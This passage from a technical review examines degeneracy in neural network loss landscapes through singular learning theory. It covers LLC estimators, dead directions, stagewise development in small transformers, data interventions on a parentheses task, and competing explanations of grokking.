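A ranking can still be useful. When Furman and Lau trained deep linear networks from small weights, a modified version of the estimate rose each time the network moved from one saddle to the next and its rank increased. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) similarly applies the estimator to saved copies of transformers.

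### Removing noise from the loss values

Cai's proposal, from June 2026, avoids having to choose a starting loss. It builds on a result by Imai from 2019, which replaces the average rise in loss with the variance:

λ ≈ (nβ)² × variance of L(w)

For the loss w^(2k) without a pull, nβw^(2k) follows a gamma distribution whose variance equals its mean, so the variance is also 1/(2k). Adding a constant to the loss doesn't change the variance.

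But a batch gives a noisy value of the loss, and multiplying by (nβ)² greatly amplifies the noise. In Cai's simulation of w², nβ was 10,000 and each recorded loss was the average of 64 noisy readings with a standard deviation of 0.002. The noise added 6.25 to an estimate that should have been about 0.55.

Cai's method draws several fresh batches at each sampled point, uses their spread to measure how much of the variance is noise, and subtracts that part. For w² it reduced the estimate from 6.83 to 0.58. For w₁²w₂² it gave 0.43, close to the 0.42 that Cai calculated for the variance at this temperature.

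Cai then trained five small networks on MNIST for 100 passes through the data (epochs) and applied several versions of the estimate to the same chains. The table shows averages over the five networks.

| Epoch | Rise above the loss at w* | Rise above the lowest loss in the chain | Variance, uncorrected | Variance, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3,161 | 235 | 3,084 | 1,385 |
| 40 | 253 | 117 | 801 | 180 |
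| 100 | 373 | 91 | 559 | 228 |

Between epochs 40 and 100, two of the four measures rise and two fall, so whether the networks appear to become more or less degenerate depends on which measure is used. Correcting the variance for noise matters here because noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance at epoch 40.

The corrected column is still not a reliable measurement of λ. A slope in the loss inflates the variance by as much as it lowers the average rise, which may explain part of the high value at epoch 1. The late increase also disappeared when Cai removed the linear component of the loss. The method corrects only the recorded losses, so gradient noise in the steps still affects where the chain goes. The simulations with two weights avoided this problem by using exact gradients.

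### The order of a single dead direction

*Measuring Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, July 2026) uses a method that needs no sampling. The method finds one direction that the network has stopped using and measures how the network responds to moving along it.

Suppose a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights all start at zero and grow in proportion to a distance r. With a ReLU activation, the neuron's output grows as r and its effect on the network as r². With a squared ReLU, the effect grows as r³. This exponent is the order k. The squared error grows as r^(2k), so the direction taken alone has a coefficient of 1/(2k), which is 1/6 for a squared ReLU.

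Shirodkar estimates k from the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's predictions respond to a small change in the weights. Along a dead direction, the Fisher information grows as r^(2(k−1)), so plotting it against r on logarithmic axes gives a straight line with slope 2(k−1), from which k can be calculated.

The method recovered the expected orders in many small tests. For deep linear networks with three, four and five layers, the estimates were 3.00, 4.02 and 5.07. For vision transformers trained on 100 classes of ImageNet, they were 3.00 with squared ReLU and about 2.0 with GELU. The method returned no order when no clean dead direction had formed.

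Symmetries can distort the estimate. A rotation that leaves the output unchanged follows a curve in parameter space, and a straight line along the tangent slowly departs from that curve, so the resulting slope looks like order 2. Shirodkar distinguishes symmetry directions from directions in use by the size of the Fisher information, which in one case was a million times smaller along the symmetry direction.

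The order of a direction and the λ of the solution are different quantities. For the loss w₁²w₂², a diagonal line through the origin has order 2 and a coefficient of 1/4, but λ at the origin is 1/2. Calculating λ from the orders requires knowing how all the sets of solutions intersect, which Shirodkar can work out only for models simple enough to analyse completely.

One comparison trained a small network with squared ReLU using SGD and AdamW, a variant of Adam. Both optimizers left dead directions of order 3, but the restricted local learning coefficient differed between them by a factor of about thirty. This coefficient is estimated by SGLD sampling in which only some of the weights move, an idea developed in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024).

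The activation function fixes the order of a dead direction regardless of how the neuron died, so the thirtyfold difference does not mean that one optimizer's dead direction is thirty times as degenerate. The restricted coefficient depends on every weight in the sampled group, including those still in use, and on the scale that the sampler explores. If the loss along a direction is cr⁶, the coefficient is 1/6 for every positive c. But if c is so small that the pull alone confines the samples, the estimate is proportional to c, so a thirtyfold difference in c produces a thirtyfold difference in the estimate.

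The comparison suggests that the two optimizers left the network in regions where the loss responds very differently to perturbation. It doesn't show that gradient noise caused the difference, because AdamW also rescales every step and applies weight decay separately from the gradient. A restricted estimate for a single neuron was negative, so these values can't safely be interpreted as learning coefficients.

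### Arriving at a degenerate solution and being drawn to it

Results from the estimator appear to support the Bayesian picture. When Lau and colleagues trained the ResNet-18 with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum, its estimated λ was lower and its test accuracy higher. They also trained the MNIST network 80 times with SGD and 80 times with entropy-SGD, which is designed to find large regions of low loss. The estimated λ was lower with entropy-SGD.

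The ResNet result may partly reflect curvature. Large learning rates keep SGD away from sharp minima, as in the one-parameter landscapes. With chains this short, a drop in curvature from 1 to 0.1 cuts a direction's contribution to the estimate by three quarters, even though λ stays the same. The chains in the tests on deep linear networks were 15 to 130 times as long, as measured by the product δnβT, which reflects how much time a chain has to spread. Repeating the ResNet estimates with much longer chains would show how much of the trend remains.

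Even an exact λ at the end of training would show only where SGD ended up, not why. Degenerate solutions take up more volume, so a method that stopped at the first good solution it found would often stop at a degenerate one, even if nothing attracted it to degeneracy. A network with small initial weights also starts near a highly degenerate saddle and may end with a low λ because it never moved far away. In the MNIST experiment, the estimates of λ rose during training under both optimizers, which fits this explanation better than a steady pull towards degeneracy.

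Testing for attraction requires starting points with the same loss and different λ. A researcher could write the function of a small network into a larger one in two ways, once with the spare neurons at zero and once with spare neurons that are active but cancel each other out. After checking that λ differs, the researcher would continue training from both points in three ways:

- with SGD
- with gradient descent on all the data, at the same learning rate
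- with gradient descent plus isotropic noise of the same total strength as the gradient noise

If only SGD moves to the solution with lower λ, the uneven gradient noise is responsible. If isotropic noise has the same effect, the volume mechanism that Larsson studied could explain the move. None of the runs should use weight decay, which can remove spare neurons by itself. Even then, a move to lower λ in one network would not prove that SGD responds to λ, because in the identity task SGD moved a long way between solutions with exactly the same λ.

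An experiment by Shirodkar comes closer to such a test by varying the noise while keeping the architecture fixed. A wide network with squared ReLU learned to imitate a smaller one, with five levels of label noise and three random seeds. SGD left dead neurons at every level, and they were closer to zero when the noise was stronger, as the theory of stochastic collapse predicts. But they also died without label noise, so weight decay alone may have been enough. Adam also left dead neurons at every level, whereas with AdamW the spare neurons fitted the noise and stayed alive whenever the labels were noisy. Adam and AdamW differ mainly in how they apply weight decay, so the way it is applied can determine whether a network ends up with dead neurons.

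## Transformers and the structure inside them

Most evidence on degeneracy in transformers comes from training a network as usual and estimating its LLC along the way. The estimate changes in stages, and many of the stages coincide with new structure inside the network. It is harder to tell whether degeneracy helps cause these changes, though one experiment that alters the training data comes close to testing this.

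A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token at each position. Its attention heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one. Most transformers also contain ordinary layers of neurons (MLPs). Every component reads from and adds to a shared vector at each position, called the residual stream.

### Two small transformers

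In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland and colleagues follow two networks through training. The first is a language model with about 3.4 million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads each, and no MLPs. They trained it for 50,000 steps on 5 million sequences of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text.

The second transformer has 51,717 parameters, with MLPs and two layers of four heads, and it solves small regression problems. Each training sequence contains eight pairs of a four-component input x and an output y. The output is t·x plus noise of variance 0.125. The vector t is fixed within a sequence but changes between sequences, so the network has to infer it from the earlier pairs. Researchers call this in-context learning because the network adapts to its input while its weights stay fixed.

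The regression network used Adam without weight decay, and the language model used AdamW with weight decay. Because neither was trained with plain SGD, the theory in the earlier sections applies to them only loosely.

Hoogland and colleagues divided training into stages by estimating the LLC at many saved copies of each network, smoothing the resulting curve and computing its slope against the logarithm of the step number. A stage ends where the curve is briefly flat. The boundaries depend on the spacing of the copies, the amount of smoothing and the threshold for "flat", but once these are fixed, the procedure needs no human judgment. The stages were similar across five runs of each network with different random seeds, except that the language model's last stage split into two stages in three of its runs.

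| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in estimated LLC | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | predicts from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | uses word order and common phrases |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | heads that look at the previous token form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | induction heads form |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | nothing identified |
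| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | ignores the earlier pairs and predicts zero |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | learns in context |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | gets worse on unusually large inputs |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | more normalisation weights shrink to zero |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | nothing identified |

### What formed in each stage

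At the end of LM1, the language model's predictions were close to the bigram frequencies of the training text (how often one token follows another). The average mismatch was only 0.3 nats above the lowest possible value. Up to that point, deleting the model's information about word order barely changed its loss. During LM2, the same deletion began to raise the loss, and the model got much better at predicting common sequences of three and four tokens.

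The model formed an induction circuit, which completes patterns that have already appeared in the text, during LM3 and LM4. Because the model's vocabulary is small, the name "Dursley" is split into "D", "urs" and "ley". When "D" appears again, an induction head in the second layer attends to the token that followed the first "D" and raises the probability of "urs". It can find that token because a head in the first layer has already marked each position with the token before it. These heads began to read from and write to the same part of the residual stream during LM2, before their attention patterns or the model's predictions showed any sign of the circuit.

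In the regression network, the best prediction without context is zero, because t averages to zero. The network first learned to predict zero, then began to use the earlier pairs. The boundaries on either side of LR2 are easy to see in the network's loss curve, but the one between LR3 and LR4 is much harder to see, so the LLC adds more information there. The trace and largest eigenvalues of the Hessian revealed only one of the network's four boundaries.

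Hoogland and colleagues drew the boundaries first and then looked for changes that matched them, using different measures for each network. This makes some matches easier to find, and they don't claim to have found every important change. A one-layer language model fits the pattern less well. It reached the bigram stage at the same step, 900, but this was the second boundary in its LLC curve instead of the first. The LLC estimate had dropped between steps 400 and 900, and they did not investigate why.

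These estimates are not strictly learning coefficients. The language model's estimate rises by about 58 during training, while half its parameter count is 1.7 million. The sampler's pull towards the trained weights explains part of this gap. With the regression network's settings, a direction of curvature 1 contributes half of what it should to the estimate. In the language model, the contribution is halved at a curvature of about 5, or about 9 if the larger of the two printed values for the pull is correct. The estimates therefore mostly reflect steep directions, and they can change with the curvature even if λ doesn't.

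### Why the LLC rises

The loss falls a great deal in the early stages, and in the free energy formula a large enough fall in loss outweighs a rise in λ. Hoogland and colleagues suggest, by analogy, that training might go through a series of changes that each lower the loss and raise λ, as a Bayesian learner does when it sees more data.

The analogy does not explain when the stages happen. In LM4, the loss falls by 0.40 while the estimated LLC rises by 8.62. Setting 0.40n equal to 8.62 log n gives a crossing near n = 100, after which the posterior should put more weight on the solution with induction heads. But the model had already trained on 850,000 sequences when LM4 began. The LLC estimate may be much too low, but the true LLC would have to rise by about 25,000 in this stage to delay the crossing that long. More likely, the optimizer takes many steps to build a circuit that a Bayesian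 learner would have switched to long before.

Networks with small initial weights start near highly degenerate saddles, so a rise in the LLC early in training can also be explained without Bayesian arguments. LLC estimates for deep linear networks showed a similar rise as the networks learned one mode after another.

### Stages in which the LLC falls

LM3, LR3 and LR4 are harder to explain. In each, the loss fell slightly and the estimated LLC also fell. In the language model, the LLC fell by only about 3% of its earlier rise. In the regression network, LR3 and LR4 together reversed about a third of the earlier rise.

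Both terms of the free energy decrease in these stages, so a Bayesian learner would prefer the later solution however much data it had, and would not have settled on the earlier one. Hoogland and colleagues point this out and treat these stages as an open problem. The stages move in the direction a Bayesian learner would prefer, but they show that training passed through a solution more complex than necessary.

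The regression network changed most visibly in its layer normalisation. These layers rescale the vector at each position to a standard size and then multiply each component by a trained weight. During LR3 and LR4, a large share of the weights in the final normalisation layer went to zero, and weights in earlier normalisation layers began to do the same. By the end, the network computed its prediction from a handful of the 64 components. Weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) are common causes of this kind of collapse, but the network was trained without either.

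Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this collapse accounts for part of the fall in the LLC. The size of its effect should depend on the layer. In an earlier layer, one normalisation weight may scale the input to 64 other weights. If it is not zero, each of the 64 products must have a particular value, which contributes 32 to λ. If the normalisation weight and the matching bias are both zero, the other 64 weights can take any value, and the contribution drops to 1 at most. In the final layer, where only one output counts, each normalisation weight forms a product with a single other weight. As in the two-weight network, λ is then 1/2 whether or not the product is zero. Any reduction in the LLC from collapse in this layer must therefore come from earlier weights, which can take any value once the output no longer depends on the component they write to.

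These calculations assume that weights reach exactly zero, but real weights only get close. Hoogland and colleagues also name other possible contributors. For instance, the network began to encode inputs and outputs in overlapping parts of the residual stream, and some attention heads began to attend to fixed positions regardless of the input.

Falling curvature could also explain the drop in the LLC, given how the estimator works. The Hessian measures fell with the LLC early in LR3, but from about step 120,000 they rose while the LLC kept falling, so the general level of curvature cannot explain LR4. However, a few large eigenvalues dominate both measures, so many smaller ones could have shrunk unnoticed.

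Gradient noise may also have driven the collapse. The labels were noisy, so the gradients stayed noisy throughout, as they do when SGD drifts along a set of minima. The learning rate rose until step 250,000 and then fell, so it was still rising during LR3 and most of LR4. This timing fits a noise effect, but the theory is for SGD, not Adam. Training the same network with several batch sizes would be a simple test.

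### An ability that fades

By about step 23,000, the regression network could learn in context even when the inputs were moderately larger than usual. But between steps 75,000 and 130,000 it got worse on inputs with more than about three times the usual variance, although it continued to improve on typical sequences. It also continued to improve when t was unusually large, so it did not get worse on all unfamiliar data.

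Very large inputs are extremely rare in the training data, so the loss hardly depends on them. A network can drop whatever handles them with almost no increase in loss. If dropping it also frees some weights, λ falls. This would explain why the ability faded as the LLC fell, but the experiment does not show that one led to the other. The change was not visible in the training loss, which kept going down.

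### One attention head at a time

The LLC of a whole network cannot show which part of the network is changing. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* adapts the LLC in two ways. The weight-refined version varies only one component's weights, such as those of a single attention head, and holds the rest fixed. The data-refined version measures the loss on a chosen kind of data instead of the whole training distribution.

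The two-weight network with output abx shows what the weight-refined version measures. When the correct output is x, the solutions lie on the curve ab = 1, and varying either weight alone gives a coefficient of 1/2. When the correct output is zero and the neuron is dead, with b = 0 and a nonzero, varying a does not change the loss, so the coefficient for a is 0, while the coefficient for b is still 1/2. In both cases λ for the whole network is 1/2, so only the refined version shows that a is unused in the second case. In the first case the coefficients for a and b sum to 1, so the coefficients of individual weights need not add up to λ for the whole network.

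Restricting the data has a similar effect. A model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has λ = 1 on inputs that vary in both components. On inputs where x₂ is always zero, w₂ doesn't affect the output, so λ = 1/2.

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues applied both versions to the heads of the same two-layer language model. The heads' curves started out similar, then separated into distinct shapes for different types of head. The data-refined version showed which kinds of data each head came to specialise in. By combining the two versions, they found a previously unidentified circuit that handles multigrams, which are patterns of several tokens.

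This is useful for interpretability because the method can detect a change before anyone knows what to look for, whereas most measures of a circuit's progress require researchers to know how the circuit works first. Researchers still have to work out what the change consists of, as the unexplained dip in LM3 shows.

### Degeneracy as an obstacle to interpretation

*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Bushnaq and colleagues, treats degeneracy mainly as a nuisance. If many settings of the weights implement the same algorithm, much of what researchers see in a network's weights and activations (the values its components produce) is arbitrary.

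Attention heads are a simple case. A head multiplies its input by a matrix W_V and then by a matrix W_O, and only the product of the two matrices affects the output. In the small language model, the vector between them has 32 components, so any invertible 32 × 32 matrix could be inserted there, followed by its inverse, without changing what the model does. This gives each head 1,024 free directions. What a single component represents, such as the seventh, therefore depends on which of these equivalent solutions training happened to reach.

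Researchers know about this case and look at the product instead. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that there should be more degeneracy of a less obvious kind, because singular learning theory predicts it in trained networks that generalise well. This degeneracy depends on the solution, so it is not visible in the architecture. On this view, researchers should first find a description of the network that does not change when the weights move along degenerate directions, and then interpret that description. For example, the residual networks trained to compute the identity had first layers that differed by an arbitrary rotation, but the lengths of their hidden vectors and the angles between them agreed.

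The argument relies on theory that holds at the global minimum of the loss, which real networks don't reach. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this and propose changes to the theory. They also use a link between modularity and degeneracy to develop a way to search for modules, which are parts of a network that work largely on their own.

This is compatible with using the LLC. The freedom between W_V and W_O is one of the symmetries that Murfet calls boring, since every head has it, but a head that could lose half its weights without affecting the loss has a degeneracy specific to that head. Removing all degeneracy from the description without first recording it would discard what the refined LLC measures.

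*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) develops the idea further with attribution-based parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into a sum of simple parts, chosen so that as few as possible matter for any one input. A part that doesn't matter for some inputs can be removed for those inputs without harm, so it is a degenerate direction on that subset of the data. This method finds the subsets itself, whereas the data-refined LLC measures degeneracy on a subset the researcher has already chosen.

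The method builds on the 2024 argument but does not test it. A direct test would take networks whose algorithm is known, such as small transformers trained on artificial tasks, and compare how well researchers or an automatic procedure recover the algorithm with and without the degeneracy.

### From correlation to intervention

None of the results so far show that degeneracy guides training. The LLC is a property of the weights, so any large change in what a network computes is likely to change it. A training method with no bias toward degeneracy would still produce an LLC curve with stages that match the growth of circuits. Hoogland and colleagues describe their evidence as suggestive and leave establishing a causal link to future work. The stages with a falling LLC are somewhat stronger evidence, because the small gain in accuracy doesn't explain them well. But networks can also lose neurons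 or normalisation weights through other mechanisms, several of them unrelated to λ.

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) intervene on the training data to change what forms inside a network. They use a quantity called the susceptibility, which describes how a measurement of the network responds when one example gets more weight in the training data. To estimate it, they sample parameters near those of a trained network, as when estimating the LLC. For each sample, they record how far the overall loss has risen and how high the loss on that example is relative to the overall loss. The susceptibility is minus the covariance of these two numbers.

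If χ is the matrix of susceptibilities, with a row for each measurement and a column for each example, a small change h in the weights of the examples changes the measurements by approximately χh. Researchers who want a particular change in the measurements can solve for the smallest h that produces it.

In a first experiment, Wang and Murfet targeted the induction circuit in the small language model. They identified the tokens most closely associated with the circuit, multiplied those tokens' contribution to the training loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four networks for each value. With a multiplier of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With a multiplier of 2 or 4, they formed earlier and were stronger. Networks trained on the unmodified loss typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those trained with a multiplier of 4 often had three.

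The susceptibilities clearly picked out relevant tokens, but we can infer little about degeneracy from this. If training doesn't reward a network for completing repeated phrases, we shouldn't expect it to learn how, whatever its loss landscape looks like. Calculating the susceptibilities also took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

### Two algorithms for the same data

Their second experiment targets λ itself. The task, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2025, is to decide whether a sequence of up to 40 parentheses is correctly nested. The sequence (()()) is, and ))(( is not. The training data contain no sequences like the second one, which has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order. A network can therefore get every training example right with either of two algorithms:

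- Nested checks whether the parentheses are correctly nested.
- Equal-Count checks only whether the numbers of opening and closing parentheses match.

The excluded sequences show whether a network has learned Nested or Equal-Count, because Nested rejects them all, scoring 1, and Equal-Count accepts them all, scoring 0.

At equal loss, λ should determine which of the two algorithms is favored, so Wang and Murfet looked for training examples that would raise λ more for one algorithm than for the other. In their derivation, the best change to the data is proportional to the difference between an example's susceptibilities under the two algorithms. They state this for susceptibility vectors that are perpendicular and of equal length, but only equal length is needed.

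They computed susceptibilities for 1,024 training examples in 30 trained networks and compared the three networks that scored highest on the excluded sequences with the three that scored lowest. Two types of example stood out, and both algorithms reject them. A sequence can be pictured as a path that goes up one step for each opening parenthesis and down one for each closing parenthesis. "Almost nested" sequences would be correct without two extra closing parentheses at the end, so the path drops below zero only in its last two steps. "Almost equal" sequences also have two extra parentheses of one kind, but their paths spend at least as much time below zero as above it.

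The original dataset had 100,000 correct and 100,000 incorrect sequences. For one modified version, Wang and Murfet replaced 36,600 of the incorrect sequences with almost nested ones. For the other, they removed 67,100 incorrect sequences and added four copies each of about 19,000 almost equal ones. That adds about 76,000 sequences, more than they removed, so either the second dataset was slightly larger or one of the figures is wrong. They trained 100 new networks on each dataset, one for each combination of ten random initialisations and ten orderings of the data.

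| Training data | Intended effect | Measured effect on the LLC | Average score on excluded sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | none | 0.310 |
| With almost nested sequences | raise λ for Nested | rose for Nested, hardly changed for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| With almost equal sequences | raise λ for Equal-Count | fell for both, and more for Nested | 0.497 |

With the almost nested sequences, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. With the almost equal ones, the average score rose by about 0.19. If every network had learned one algorithm perfectly, this would mean the number that learned Nested rose from 31 to about 50. Some networks fall in between, so these counts are approximate.

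Both changes went in the intended direction, and this is the closest the transformer work described here comes to a causal test. The LLC measurements agree with the theory for the first dataset. For the second, the theory predicted that λ would rise for Equal-Count, but it fell for both algorithms, although the gap still moved in favour of Nested.

Wang and Murfet suggest that the data changed too much for a linear approximation to hold. The definition of the susceptibility may be another reason. Suppose the loss near a solution is cw²/2 for a single weight w, and the loss on one example is ew²/2, with e larger than c. Giving this example more weight makes the valley steeper, so the samples stay closer to the minimum and their average loss on the original data falls, which makes the susceptibility negative. But λ on the new data is still 1/2, and its estimate goes up because the sampler's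 pull toward the solution matters less in a steeper valley. The sign of a susceptibility can therefore wrongly predict whether the estimated LLC rises or falls.

The same pull makes the measured changes in the LLC less certain. With the sampler settings for this task, a direction of curvature 5 contributes half of what it should to the estimate, so increased curvature could explain part of the rise for Nested.

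The results also have a simpler explanation that does not involve λ. In an almost nested sequence, the path is below zero only at the very end, so a network has little chance to learn to detect this, and the difference in counts is a more dependable clue. In an almost equal sequence, the path is below zero for long stretches, which makes its position a better clue and should favour Nested. One could have predicted both shifts from these differences.

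The assumption of equal loss is doubtful too. Two networks can both classify every training example correctly and still have different losses, because the loss also depends on how much probability they assign to the correct answers. With 200,000 examples, a difference of 0.0006 in the average loss can cancel a difference of 10 in λ. The modified data may have changed the two algorithms' losses as well as their λ.

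The results on the original data also fit poorly with the idea that training samples from the posterior. About twice as many networks learned Equal-Count as Nested. With 200,000 examples and equal loss, a posterior would give odds near two to one only if the two values of λ were within about 0.07 of each other, or if the smaller terms in the free energy cancelled the difference. A gap of 1 would give odds of about 200,000 to one. The mix of outcomes suggests that the initial weights and the order of the data often decide which algorithm a network learns. Wang and Murfet call the link between SGD and the posterior a hypothesis, though they count their results as evidence for it.

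The only control was training on the original data. A better one would replace the same number of incorrect sequences with others that are just as unusual but have the same susceptibility under both algorithms. If the scores stayed near 0.31, that would show that the shift depends on the difference in susceptibility. Connecting the result to λ would also require matching the losses of the two algorithms on the new data and checking that the shift in scores follows the gap in λ across many datasets.

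## Grokking, where a network memorises before it generalises

In the parentheses task, each trained network ended with one of two algorithms that fit the training data. In grokking, a single network moves from one such solution to another. It first memorises its training examples, getting nearly all of them right while doing poorly on new ones. Long after the training loss has become low, it starts to get new examples right too. Power and colleagues first described this in 2022.

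The standard task is modular addition, in which sums wrap around at a prime number p, as hours do on a clock. With p = 53, the sum of 40 and 20 is 7. The network trains on some of the p² = 2,809 pairs of numbers.

The training loss hardly changes as a grokking network moves from memorising to generalising, so degeneracy is a natural candidate for the cause. The network must still be pushed by weight decay or by the small loss that remains, because the labels in modular addition contain no noise. Without weight decay, SGD would stop at an exact fit, as it does on the axes of the two-weight network.

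### Learning coefficients of quadratic networks

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz, Danait and Li, March 2026) explains grokking as a move from a memorising solution with a higher λ to a generalising one with a lower λ. To support this, it derives formulas for λ in a small network.

The input represents each of the two numbers as a list of p entries, with a 1 marking the number. Each of K hidden neurons takes a weighted sum of these 2p entries and squares it. The neuron multiplies this square by each of its p outgoing weights and adds the products to the p outputs, one for each possible answer. The loss is the squared error after subtracting each output's average over the examples.

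Early in training, the network may be in the lazy regime, where the first layer barely changes and the second layer fits the labels using whatever features the first layer started with. For this regime, Cullen and colleagues prove that

λ = ½ p min(l, K)

where l is the number of independent features that random neurons can produce. They give only bounds for modular addition, but l is easy to find. Combinations of squared sums can single out any one pair of numbers, so l = p². For widths below p², λ is therefore ½pK. (If the whole network is replaced by its linear approximation around the starting weights, λ is half the number of directions in which that linear model can change.)

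Later, in the feature-learning regime, the first layer changes too. A neuron then has 2p incoming and p outgoing weights, 3p in all. Multiplying the incoming weights by a factor and dividing the outgoing ones by its square changes nothing, which leaves 3p − 1 directions that matter. If the neurons are unrelated to one another, their directions add up, and

λ = ½ K(3p − 1)

The main experiment used p = 53 and K = 1,024 neurons. Each neuron has 158 directions that matter, so the network has 161,792, and λ is half that, 80,896.

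| Solution | Formula | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy, first layer fixed | ½pK | 27,136 |
| Feature learning, all 1,024 neurons in use | ½K(3p − 1) | 80,896 |
| Feature learning, 100 distinct neurons in use | ½ × 100 × (3p − 1) | 7,900 |

At equal training loss, the posterior favours the generalising solution only if that solution has the lower λ. But when all neurons are in use, the formulas give it three times the λ of the lazy solution. Cullen and colleagues allow for solutions that use fewer distinct neurons, and with 343 or fewer, the generalising solution has the lower λ.

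Even then, the comparison is uneven, because only the lazy formula treats the 108,544 weights of the first layer as fixed. If they can vary, the second formula also applies to a memorising solution with 1,024 unrelated neurons, and both solutions get the same λ. Any difference must come from neurons that the generalising solution leaves unused or duplicates. Even an unused neuron, whose 53 outgoing weights are all zero, can add as much as 26.5 to λ, because moving any of those weights may raise the loss.

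The second formula also gives too high a value at this size. The loss depends on the weights only through 53 outputs for each of 2,809 inputs, or 148,877 numbers, so λ can't exceed about 74,400 when it is half the number of independent directions. The estimate is too high because the formula assumes inputs more varied than pairs of markers. Cullen and colleagues call it a reference value and warn that trained networks may have a lower λ.

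### What happened to the LLC during training

In the main experiment, Cullen and colleagues trained networks from 100 random seeds with learning rate η = 0.0001, weight decay of 0.00001 and batches of 128. Their standard setup trains on 40% of the pairs, about 1,120 examples. The estimated LLC peaked and then fell as accuracy on new pairs rose, while training accuracy stayed the same. The estimate therefore gave information about generalisation that training accuracy did not, even though both used only training data.

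The trace of the Hessian did almost as well. It peaked and fell along with the LLC until the networks had generalised. Afterwards, the LLC kept falling while the trace rose. The measurements during the switch therefore give no reason to prefer an explanation based on λ over one based on curvature. The numerical values of the LLC don't help decide between them, because changing only the sampler's settings moved the estimate by orders of magnitude.

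The final LLC grew in proportion to K, although networks of every width generalised. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a wide network is not just a narrow one with redundant neurons. This agrees with their formula but is hard to reconcile with their explanation, which requires the generalising solution to leave many neurons unused. Both can be true only if the number of neurons in use grows with the width but stays well below it.

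They also tried different learning rates and measured the severity of grokking as the average gap between training and validation accuracy over the run. Larger learning rates gave less severe grokking and a lower LLC peak, which they interpret as SGD avoiding regions of high LLC. A simpler explanation is that larger steps cover the same path in fewer epochs. The measure also scores any run that ends below 95% validation accuracy as zero, so a run that never generalises gets the same score as one that generalises immediately.

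Large learning rates can cause such failures. Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, trained networks on 20% of the pairs for p = 127. With Adam, learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 led to generalising solutions, while 0.005 led to memorising ones. Tian attributes this to small steps keeping the network within the basin of the generalising solution. The result fits better with an account in which the training path determines the outcome than with one in which more noise leads to lower λ.

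### Weight decay and the size of the weights

The best-known rival explanation is that the memorising solution has larger weights than the generalising one, and the network generalises once weight decay has shrunk its weights enough. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) proves part of this for very small learning rates and weight decay. It shows that after the network memorises the training data, gradient descent moves through the zero-loss solutions in a way that minimises the norm (length) of the weight vector.

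This account gives a time as well as a direction. Weight decay of strength γ multiplies the weights by 1 − ηγ at each step, so if nothing else changes the norm, its square falls from V₁ to V₂ in about

(1/(2ηγ)) log(V₁/V₂) steps.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* that the delay follows this form up to a constant factor. In their 293 runs, the networks that grokked had V₁/V₂ between 7.5 and 28.5. With η = 0.001 and γ = 1, the formula gives a delay of between 1,000 and 1,700 steps for these ratios.

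Their weight-decay sweep supports the account over a limited range. Grokking took about 12,700 steps at γ = 0.1 and about 2,100 at γ = 1, a sixfold reduction, whereas the formula predicts a tenfold one. None of ten runs grokked at γ = 0.001 or γ = 0.01, and only three of ten did at γ = 2. The runs at weak decay may have failed only because they stopped too early, since the formula predicts more than 100,000 steps at γ = 0.01.

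Truong and colleagues also found that SGD failed to grok at settings where AdamW reliably grokked. Under SGD, strong weight decay can outweigh the loss, as it did for the product of two weights in the section on single neurons, in which case the network never memorises the data. AdamW rescales the gradients but not the weight decay, which lets the network fit the data first. Differences in gradient noise are unlikely to explain the result.

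In the quadratic network, splitting one neuron into two equal halves leaves the function unchanged but raises the smallest possible weight penalty by 26%. Weight decay therefore favours solutions with fewer distinct neurons, which tend to have a lower λ, so both accounts predict a falling LLC.

However, weight decay was probably too weak to cause the switch in the experiments of Cullen and colleagues. They describe their training as SGD and give a standard length of 100,000 epochs, or about 900,000 steps. With ηγ equal to one billionth, weight decay alone would shrink the weights by less than 0.1% over that many steps. Under Adam, its effect could be much larger if it were included in the gradient that Adam rescales. These runs are therefore a problem for the norm account, but they don't establish the account based on λ.

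### Holding the norm fixed

Weight norm correlates with grokking, but *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal link as unclear. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) test it by intervention in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. They trained two-layer networks on modular addition with AdamW, using the whole training set at every step so that there was no gradient noise. Without intervention, the networks generalised when their norm had fallen to nearly the same value each time. For p = 59, the norm was between 54.8 and 56.4 whether they trained on 30% or 65% of the pairs.

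They then rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple ρ of that value. The networks still grokked at every norm tested. Between ρ = 0.85 and ρ = 1.15, the time to grok was proportional to e^(7.5ρ), so raising ρ by 0.1 roughly doubled it. Rescaling the weights only once had little effect, because the norm soon returned to its usual course.

Grokking therefore doesn't require the norm to fall, but the size of the norm strongly affects how long grokking takes. The experiment also shows that grokking doesn't generally require gradient noise. It doesn't show whether λ fell in these runs, since λ can change even when the norm is fixed.

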